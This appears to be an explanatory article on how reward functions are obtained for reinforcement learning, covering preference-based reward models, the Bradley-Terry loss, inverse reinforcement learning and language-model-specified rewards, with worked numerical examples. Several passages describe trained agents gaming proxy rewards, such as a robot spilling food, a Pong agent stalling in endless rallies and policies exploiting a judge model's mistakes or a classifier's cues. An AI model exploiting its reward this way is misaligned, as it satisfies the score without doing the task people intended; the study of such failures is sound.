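# Reward Models Learned from Preferences and Demonstrations, Compared with Rewards Specified by Language Models

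## Reward functions and the two ways of obtaining one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores what it did, and a training algorithm changes the agent so that later attempts score higher. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. In each case the reward function is the only description of the task that training uses, so training does nothing to preserve what the function leaves out.

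For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward function. There are two common substitutes. One is to collect behaviour that people have judged or demonstrated and fit a function to it by supervised learning, which adjusts a model until its outputs match known answers. The other is to describe the behaviour to a large language model and use the reward it produces.

### The parts of the problem

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates a robot arm holding a spoon of small spheres that stand for food. The robot has to bring them to a person's mouth without spilling. Each attempt lasts 20 seconds, and the robot makes ten movements a second, for a total of 200 steps.

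At each step the robot receives a description of the situation, the *state*: the position and tilt of the spoon, the angles of the arm's seven joints, the position of the person's head, the force on the spoon. It responds with an *action*, here seven numbers that set how far each joint turns. The record of states and actions over one attempt is a *trajectory*. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in a given state. In this case it is a small neural network, and training consists of changing the network's weights. After every action the reward function returns a number, the *reward*, and the sum of the rewards over the attempt is the *return*. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

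J(π) = average, over trajectories produced by π, of R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, R is the reward function and T is the number of steps. Many implementations also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. Roy explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that with a factor of 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps ahead hardly count. A feeding attempt lasts twice that many steps. Erickson and colleagues trained each policy for 50,000 attempts, and their best feeding robot then succeeded in 88% of trials with a person who held still.

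The same vocabulary applies to a chatbot. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the trajectory usually has a single step, so the reward and the return are the same number.

### Why people struggle to write the reward themselves

The feeding task does have a hand-written reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, set it out as a weighted sum:

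R = w₁ × (−distance from spoon to mouth) + w₂ × (−size of the action) + w₃ × (food term) + (preference score)

The food term depends on how much food is in the mouth and how much is on the floor. The preference score subtracts penalties for things a person would dislike, and Erickson and colleagues had to choose the weight of each. They used 1.0 for food spilled on the person and for food that enters the mouth too fast, 0.25 for the speed of the robot's hand, and 0.05 for forces above 10 newtons near the mouth. It is hard to tell from these weights how a trained robot will trade a spill against a quicker meal, because the penalties are in different units and add up over 200 steps.

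Roy says the difficulty generally arises because a designer writes a reward that favours the right behaviour in the situations they picture, while training carries the agent into situations they never pictured. Repairs are awkward too, because the terms compete with one another and accumulate over time, so changing one weight can have effects far from where the designer intended. Roy quotes the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto: "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." Whether that also achieves the designer's purpose depends entirely on the reward, and some purposes have no obvious formula. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) mentions a person who wants a "versatile" negotiator to act for them, where it isn't clear what the reward would add up.

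A version of the feeding experiment shows what can happen when a reward is too literal. Tien and colleagues fitted a reward without giving it any information about the food, though a person writing a reward by hand could easily make the same mistake. The fitted reward relied largely on the distance from spoon to mouth, along with a few irrelevant readings from the arm. The policy trained on it moved the spoon neatly to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. When the reward included the food information, the success rate was 97%. Tien and colleagues also trained a policy on the true reward while withholding the food information from the policy itself. That policy succeeded 99% of the time, which shows that only the reward needed the food information.

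### Fitting a reward, or asking for one

To fit a reward model, the user must provide many labelled examples. These are either preference comparisons, which record which of two trajectories is better, or demonstrations, which are recordings of the behaviour done well. The model's information about what the user wants comes from these labels, through a loss function that penalises the model for ordering a pair wrongly.

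A user can have a language model specify the reward by describing the goal or giving a few examples, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. The rest comes from the model's pretraining on a very large body of text, where it learned what words such as "fair" or "stubborn" usually mean.

Kwon and colleagues argue for asking a language model for the reward because labels are expensive, a new user with different wishes needs a new set of them, and a single example is not enough to fit a reward model. A prompt takes minutes to write. But they acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how much rewording a prompt will need before the language model reliably infers what the user meant.

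A language model can supply a reward in more than one way. The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates models that return reward values from models that write the reward function as program code. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which the language model labels comparisons and an ordinary reward model learns from them. The reward is still learned, but from a language model's judgement instead of a person's. The two routes also overlap because reward models for chatbots are usually pretrained language models with an added output that returns a single number, so some of what they contain comes from pretraining rather than from the labels.

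Some tasks need neither method because a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic or code that comes with tests. Developers can then reward correct answers directly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats these verifiable rewards as the newest part of language-model training and assigns style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify" to preference-based rewards. Most of what people want from a feeding robot is similarly hard to quantify.

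### Proxy rewards and gold rewards

However it is obtained, the reward used in training is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for what people want and may differ from it. To measure how much it differs, experimenters check the policy against a *gold reward*, a stronger or true reward that they don't use to train the policy. Gold rewards are seldom available outside experiments, because anyone who had one would train on it.

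Experimenters can measure a learned reward model against a known reward, called the gold reward. Tien and colleagues use the simulator's hand-written formula as the gold reward. They label pairs of trajectories with it, fit a reward model to the labels, train a policy on the fitted model alone, and then score that policy with the original formula. Language models have no such formula, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels and served as proxies. In both designs, the gold reward supplies the labels that train the proxy, but the policy never trains on the gold reward directly.

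### Distribution shift, and why training produces it

A fitted reward is only as reliable as its training data's coverage of the behaviour it scores. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues note, few if any of the recorded trajectories go behind the person's head. If a policy moves the spoon there, the reward model still returns a score, but hardly any labels inform it. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to fit a reward and the behaviour it later has to score.

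A reward model changes the inputs it has to score, because training pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high score and so away from the behaviour that people labelled. In most other uses of supervised learning, any such shift comes from outside the model. A program that sorts photographs, for example, does not alter the photographs that people take.

More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a robot arm feeds people who prefer a faster spoon up to 20 centimetres a second and dislike anything above that. The starting policy moves the spoon at between 5 and 15 centimetres a second, a range in which the rule "faster is better" orders every comparison correctly. Training on this rule then speeds the arm up to 40 centimetres a second, where the rule gives its highest score yet but the spoon hits the person's teeth. Another million comparisons between 5 and 15 would not change the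 rule, because it already orders them correctly.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general argument for language models. With unlimited comparisons drawn from the starting policy, fitting produces the reward model with the lowest error on that policy's responses. After the first update, the policy produces different responses, and a different reward model generally has the lowest error on those. Even unlimited labels and training may therefore fail to produce the best policy. The argument assumes that no reward model of the chosen type can match people's preferences exactly, which is normally true, as it was for the "faster is better" rule. New comparisons on the new responses would repair the fit, but human judges would have to keep supplying them.

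The argument does not apply exactly to a prompted language model, because the model was not fitted to the starting policy's outputs. But training still moves the policy towards outputs that the language model scores highly, and these may be unlike any that it scores reliably.

*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For each action, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

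KL(new ‖ start) = Σ new(a) × ln( new(a) / start(a) )

Suppose the feeding robot is equally likely to approach from the left or from the right before training, and approaches from the left nine times in ten afterwards. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the original is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats. If training had left the policy unchanged, the divergence would be zero. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51 nats, which is why KL divergence is not strictly a distance.

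Divergences are higher for language models, because a response can vary in far more ways than left and right. A simple way to optimise against a reward is to sample n responses and keep the highest-scoring one. Gao and colleagues give the divergence of this procedure as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 responses, about 6 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

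Developers often reduce the reward during training by a multiple of the KL divergence, to keep the policy close to the responses that the reward model learned from. But Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing the KL divergence, and that a large KL divergence can come from changes that don't affect the reward.

Tien and colleagues measured distribution shift by estimating the divergence between the states and actions in the reward model's training data and those of the finished policy, summed in both directions. The divergence was 4.7 for the reward that included the food and 45.7 for the reward that led the robot to spill it.

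### What "better aligned" means in experiments

Researchers who compare the two ways of obtaining a reward function usually report that one produced agents "better aligned" with what the user wanted, but their measures of alignment are not equivalent.

The phrase most often means agreement with a gold reward that the researchers know because they wrote it. In one of their tasks, Kwon and colleagues invent a user who rejects any offer below 30% of the money, and count how often the trained agent decides as that user would. This measure is exact and easy to repeat. But an invented user's one-line preference may be easier to convey in a prompt than the preferences of real people.

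Ratings by people come closer to measuring what matters, but they are rarer. Kwon and colleagues ran a pilot study with 10 users, who rated the agent trained on their own objective as significantly better aligned than an agent trained on a different objective. This is good evidence that the prompt had an effect, but the comparison did not include a fitted reward, so it does not show whether one would have done worse.

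In work on language models, the judge is often another model. The gold reward used by Gao and colleagues, for example, comes from a network trained on people's comparisons, so it includes any mistakes the network made in learning from them. This does no harm in their study, which examines how a proxy reward diverges from the gold reward it was learned from. It matters more when a language model supplies the training reward and a similar model is then used to judge which policy is better. The two models may make the same mistakes, in which case a policy that exploits a mistake in the first will also score well with the second.

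## Fitting a reward model to preference comparisons

Someone who cannot write the feeding robot's reward as a formula can usually watch two attempts and say which was better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few hundred to a few thousand such judgements are enough to train neural-network policies for simulated robots and Atari video games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI.

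The policy produces behaviour, and people compare pieces of it. A network learns to give the preferred piece the higher score, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on those scores. The updated policy then produces the behaviour for the next round of comparisons.

### Choosing what to compare

The first sample has to contain both good and bad behaviour, or labellers have nothing to choose between. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, wanted a character in a console game to run to a specific one of three launch pads. They began with a policy that imitated recorded human players and reached all three pads, because a random policy would rarely have left the starting area. Ouyang and colleagues likewise began with a model they had already trained on answers written by people.

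Designers also choose how much behaviour to show at once. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Longer clips were more informative than short ones, but less informative per frame, and people needed a moment to understand even a short clip. Very short clips can also be hard to judge, which may be why their agent never beat the first level of the game Qbert when it learned from human labels. Jelley and colleagues compared whole attempts, and chatbot developers usually compare whole responses. A whole attempt includes its outcome, but a single label on a 200-step feeding attempt doesn't show which steps decided it.

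The simplest way to choose pairs for people to compare is at random. Active selection looks for the pairs whose labels would improve the model most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different resamples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent people the ones on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this gave worse results than random choice. They call their method a crude approximation, and a better one might work better, but on this evidence random pairs are a reasonable default.

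Ouyang and colleagues saved labelling time by asking people to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons, but these are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled them into the data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the comparisons for a prompt in the same training step.

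### Collecting the labels

Labellers could instead score each clip out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. They also replaced the people with a program that knew the true reward and supplied either comparisons or each clip's exact total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

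Preference labels depend on the instructions given to labellers. The contractors who labelled Ouyang and colleagues' training data put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity. Anyone who reuses a preference dataset should therefore read its labelling guide.

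Fitting a reward model to comparisons requires a rule for ties. Christiano and colleagues let people answer "tie" or "can't tell". They discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, which is simpler but loses the information that a difference doesn't matter.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. One remedy is to collect several labels per pair. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people rate each pair, from one response being "much better" through "slightly better" to the other being "much better". They kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed the pair if even those were more than two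 points apart. This produces cleaner labels but removes the questions on which people really differ, so the reward model learns little about them.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Fitting a score to comparisons requires an assumption about how scores affect choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

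*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the preference model from noisy judgement. Suppose responses A and B are worth r(A) and r(B) to the labeller, who perceives these values with random errors ε_A and ε_B. The labeller picks A if r(A) + ε_A is larger than r(B) + ε_B, or equivalently if ε_B is smaller than ε_A + d, where d = r(A) − r(B).

Now assume that the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which an error falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Averaging over all the values t that ε_A can take gives

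P(A preferred) = ∫ exp(−e^(−t−d)) × e^(−t) × exp(−e^(−t)) dt

Substituting u = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) for u from zero to infinity, which is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual label. If the labeller preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and if the labeller preferred B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. A tie, counted as half of each label, gives a loss of 0.77, which would fall to 0.69 if the scores were equal. Fitting adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all the labelled pairs. *From Approximation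 to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences.

Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the actual label. In the example, this factor is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B. It is largest for pairs that the model confidently orders the wrong way round, which include the most informative pairs and also the mislabelled ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as a built-in focus on hard examples, but wrongly places the strongest effect on pairs with similar scores.

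To allow for labeling mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. For a pair with a predicted reward gap of 5, this reduces the loss on a mistaken label from 5.0 to 2.9. It also limits the loss on any single label to 3.0.

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability and losses as 1.2 and 0.4. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another. The size of the difference is less arbitrary, but it reflects how reliably labellers chose A over B, which is not quite the same as how much better A is.

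### The network that returns the score

For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used a small network with two layers of 64 units to score each step of a clip. They added up the step scores to get the clip's score.

A chatbot's reward model is built from a pretrained language model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers at each token (a word or part of a word). The language model's last layer converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with one that converts the list at the final token into a single number, then train the network on the comparisons. Scoring a response takes one pass through the network, about as much computation as generating one token. Wang and colleagues estimate that reward models that first write a critique need more than 100 times as much. The extra computation is a serious drawback in reinforcement learning,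 where the reward model may have to score hundreds of thousands of responses.

Pretraining helps because the network can already tell many kinds of text apart, so the comparisons only have to teach it which differences people care about. Jelley and colleagues tested this in their game by building two reward models with the same design. One took its description of each moment from the network that had learned to imitate human players, and the other from a random, untrained projection of the screen. On 1,400 attempts that neither model had seen, the pretrained version was more accurate at every number of comparisons they tried, and it passed 90% accuracy with only about 100 comparisons. The untrained version's results also varied widely from run to run.

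The comparison is fair, but the conditions were easy. The labels came from a fixed rule (the right pad beats a wrong pad, which beats no pad, and faster is better), so they contained no human error. The imitating network was also pretrained on 9,875 hours of the same game. A hundred comparisons would probably achieve less with human labels or with a network pretrained on something else.

### Normalising, training and collecting again

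The loss doesn't determine the zero point of the rewards, so developers have to set it before they train a policy. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero and held their spread constant. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that answers written by people scored zero on average. Jelley and colleagues rescaled theirs to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores in the training data, and call this "a crucial but often overlooked detail".

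The zero point matters most when an attempt can end early. A feeding robot that receives −0.1 for a typical step can gain by cutting the meal short, while one that receives +0.1 can gain by prolonging it. Yet the two rewards rank every pair of equally long clips the same way. The spread of the scores also matters if developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as Ouyang and colleagues did, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the penalty count for a tenth as much.

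Developers have to decide whether to keep collecting labels as the policy changes during training. Christiano and colleagues compared labelling throughout training with collecting every label at the start. A reward model fitted only to the early labels captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned not to lose points but never learned to score them, and played endless identical rallies. The researchers concluded that labelling generally has to continue during training. On the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the labels before training and the rest during it, at a decreasing rate.

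Collecting comparisons in a single round is cheaper, because the labellers aren't needed again. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons on responses from the starting model and some on responses from policies they had already trained by reinforcement learning. A developer who downloads a public dataset is in effect using a single round of comparisons, collected on other models' responses. For example, the responses in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 language models that were popular in August 2024.

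### The results of 2017 and 2022

Christiano and colleagues measured success by the true reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human labels outperformed agents trained on the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. In most of the other games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of error-free labels, or slightly worse. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no true reward, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

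Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked responses to 33,207 training prompts. The reward model had 6 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. To test how well the model generalised to new people, the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the preferences of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

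Those figures should be compared with the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, which was only 72.6%. A model may be able to exceed that rate. If it always predicted the majority's choice, it would match an individual labeller between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs or spread over all of them. The reward model was therefore somewhere between nearly as accurate as possible and about eleven points below the maximum. It was accurate enough to be useful, since labellers preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, although part of that gain came from the earlier training on written answers.

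### How current reward models are built

The loss and the architecture have changed little since 2022, and most of the progress has come from data. The table compares models on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is correct and the other contains an error, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Parameters | Comparisons | Source of the labels | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
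| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 v0.2 (2024) | 8 billion | 80,000 | people and language models | 64.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 (2024) | 70 billion | about 80,000 | as above, with strengths from GPT-4o | 75.4% |
| HelpSteer3, English (2025) | 70 billion | up to 32,413 | people | 79.9% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual (2025) | 70 billion | up to 8,063 | people | 82.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 1.7 billion | 26 million | people and language models | 78.7% |
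| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 8 billion | 26 million | people and language models | 92.8% |

The scores come from two research teams, whose figures for one older model differ by 1.5 points, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better. A higher score also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained policies with both of their reward models, and the English one scored lower but produced a much stronger chatbot.

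*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from 40 million comparisons in more than 40 public sources, many with unreliable labels. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds, people checked some of the labels by hand. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and test code by having it run. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Several language models voted on the labels for other pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

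After each round, the researchers tested the reward model on the human-checked pairs and fetched new pairs that resembled its mistakes. They fetched eight for every pair it ordered wrongly and fewer for pairs it ordered correctly with confidence. A pair it ordered correctly with a probability of 0.69 would lead them to fetch three. This is another form of active selection, based on known errors rather than disagreement between networks.

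The second stage involved no people. The researchers kept public labels that agreed with the reward model and had language models relabel the rest. They also filtered the pairs with a separate reward model fitted only to human-checked data. About 26 million pairs remained.

Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%. A version also trained on discarded pairs, with the labels reversed, reached 88.6%, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong. In September 2026, this version still had the highest RM-Bench score, 96.0%, in the table in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

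Adding more pairs did little on its own. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the previous best. Liu and colleagues also varied how people checked the pairs. The average score started at 71.0 and rose by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. In a related test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. These results suggest that someone with a fixed budget would do better to collect fewer labels and spend more time on each.

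Other teams have used preferences that people express without being asked. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. With more data and parameters, the models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, but not at predicting subjective preferences. These models work best as a starting point for further training on a smaller set of labels, especially when labels are scarce. *WildReward* (2026) learns from users' reactions in real conversations instead of pairs, and its results are comparable to those of conventional reward models.

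### What the model assumes about labellers

The Bradley-Terry derivation assumes that every labeller has the same values and makes the same kind of random error. When both assumptions hold, fitting tolerates a lot of noise because the random errors cancel out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 300,000 labels in which this kind of noise reversed about a third. The trend that its theory predicts still appeared, though slightly less cleanly, and it may take more comparisons to emerge.

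When users' tastes differ, a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons favours the majority. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of brevity. The model would fit the same gap if every user slightly preferred brief answers and chose them 60% of the time. Policy training then pushes towards brief answers for everybody, including the 40% who always prefer detailed ones. Ouyang and colleagues found only a small drop in accuracy on unfamiliar labellers, which suggests that their contractors mostly had similar preferences. But all the contractors worked from instructions written by the same researchers, so the public may well differ more.

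The size of the error also varies between annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's annotators mostly called a response "better", while another's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently, though the second group may also have had easier prompts. Their loss gives more weight to stronger preferences, so an annotator's habits can change how much weight a pair gets.

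A single score also can't represent cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that one number has to combine every quality of a response, so a safe but unhelpful answer may score the same as a helpful but risky one. Some developers fit separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but then they have to choose the weights by hand, which preference comparisons were meant to avoid.

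The most troublesome errors are those that labellers share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label records the choice without the reason for it. If most labellers prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, collecting more labels only strengthens the reward model's bias toward confident answers.

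## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Developers have to commission preference labels, but many tasks already have records of people doing them well, such as a support agent's past conversations or the worked solutions in a textbook. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function for which the recorded behaviour is close to optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. The reward is usually a neural network, although in some robot-control projects a language model reads the demonstrations and writes the reward as code.

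### Why not copy the demonstrator

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which needs no reward. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. For a language model, this is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each token of a demonstrated response from the tokens before it. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) show in *InverseRLignment* that behaviour cloning and this kind of fine-tuning have the same objective.

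Cloning goes wrong when the policy leaves the states the demonstrator visited. Skilled demonstrators rarely need to recover from a mistake, so they rarely show how. Suppose a cloned feeding robot makes a mistake on one step in 1,000. If it recovers immediately, a 200-step attempt contains 0.2 bad steps on average. If it stays off course until the end, the average is about 19, or about 71 in an attempt twice as long. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite the general result that a cloned policy's error can grow with the square of the number of steps. They take it as a reason to expect that demonstrations can provide more than fine-tuning gets from them.

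A policy trained on a reward practises in the states it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. The reward can also be useful after training. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, suggest combining it with other rewards, such as a penalty on long-winded reasoning when the demonstrator was long-winded. Neither helps if the inferred reward is wrong in unfamiliar states. Reinforcement learning also takes much more compute than fine-tuning.

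### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Real demonstrators are not perfectly consistent, so the method needs an assumption about how they err. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a demonstration as a random draw from all possible trajectories. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory τ with return R(τ) is

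P(τ) = e^(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = the sum of e^(R(τ)) over all trajectories

Better trajectories are more likely, and equally good ones are equally likely. The method is named for this distribution, which has the highest entropy, or randomness, of all distributions with the demonstrator's average behaviour. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model from the same kind of formula by narrowing the choice to two trajectories.

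Fitting maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

L = average of R(τ) over the demonstrations − ln Z

The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the reward's weights, is

∇L = average of ∇R(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇R(τ) over trajectories drawn from P

Fitting raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the current reward predicts, and lowers it for whatever the demonstrator does less often. It stops when the demonstrator's average behavior matches the predicted average.

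A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with the exit in cell 5. A demonstrator starts in cell 3 and moves right twice. Two moves allow four trajectories, and only one reaches the exit. The reward for reaching it is w points. At w = 0 all four trajectories are equally likely, so the model reaches the exit 0.25 times on average, while the demonstrator reaches it once. The gradient is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so w rises. At w = 3 the demonstrated trajectory has probability e³/(e³ + 3), or 0.87, and the gradient has fallen to 0.13. Training on a single flawless demonstration would increase w without limit, so developers stop early or penalise large weights.

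The first half of the gradient is as simple as supervised learning because it needs only the recorded data. The second half needs trajectories from a policy that is nearly optimal for the current reward, and that policy changes with every update. A computer can add up every trajectory in a corridor, but a language model has too many possible responses, so Wu and colleagues sample responses from the policy they are training. They weight each response by e^(R(τ))/π(τ), where π(τ) is its probability under the policy, to correct for the policy not yet being optimal. The reward and policy therefore train together in alternating steps.

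### Training a classifier to recognise demonstrations

A second method replaces the sum over trajectories with a classifier. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced it for simulated robots in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning. It repeats three steps:

1. The current policy produces some behaviour.
2. A classifier D learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to output the probability that a trajectory came from the demonstrator and not from the policy.
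3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce behaviour that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator.

Sun and van der Schaar use the reward ln D(τ) − ln(1 − D(τ)), where D(τ) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that response τ came from the demonstrator and not the policy. If the demonstrator gives a response with probability 0.3 and the policy gives it with probability 0.1, the best possible classifier outputs 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The reward is then ln 3, or about 1.10, so training raises the probability of that response. Once the policy also gives it with probability 0.3, the classifier outputs 0.5 and the reward is zero.

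Perfect imitation therefore leaves a reward of zero for everything, which is useless for training another policy. A variant called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by building the policy's own probability into the classifier:

D(τ) = e^(r(τ)) / (e^(r(τ)) + π(τ))

In the example, the fitted r is ln 0.3 both before and after the policy matches the demonstrations, so it can still be used as a reward. Wu and colleagues prove that training a classifier of this form is equivalent to optimizing the maximum-entropy objective.

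The classifier learns to tell who produced the behaviour, which may have little to do with how good it is. If people wrote the demonstrations and a language model wrote the other samples, punctuation may be enough to separate them. The policy then gets reward by copying the punctuation. Repeating the loop can help, because once the policy has copied a feature, that feature no longer separates the two groups and the classifier has to find another.

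### Ranking the demonstrations

Both methods above treat the demonstrator as roughly the best available, so a policy trained with either tends to be about as good as the demonstrations. In 2019 Daniel Brown and colleagues proposed ranking demonstrations of varying quality. Each pair in the ranking becomes a preference comparison, so the Bradley-Terry loss applies unchanged. Fitting the reward is then entirely supervised learning, and policy training begins only after it is finished.

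A ranking also shows a direction of improvement. If ten, five and one of the food spheres spill in three recorded meals, a reward that falls with each spill ranks the meals correctly. It also gives its highest score to a meal with no spills, which nobody demonstrated. But extending a trend is risky, as with the spoon that moved faster and faster until it hit the person's teeth. Someone also has to supply the ranking or find a substitute, such as the order of a learner's attempts from early to late.

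### What demonstrations cannot settle

In the corridor, a reward of v points for each move to the right fits the demonstration as well as a reward for reaching the exit. At v = 2.63, the demonstrated trajectory again has probability 0.87. If the exit is moved to cell 1, an agent with the exit reward goes left twice with probability 0.87, while an agent with the "move right" reward goes right twice with probability 0.87 and reaches the exit in fewer than one attempt in 200. One demonstration with the exit on the left would distinguish the two rewards, even though a thousand more in the original corridor would not.

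Other ambiguities remain even with varied demonstrations. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. So does *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state after the action and γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, the added terms cancel along a trajectory except for Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is zero wherever an attempt can end, the total addition depends only on the starting state, and the policy can do nothing to change it.

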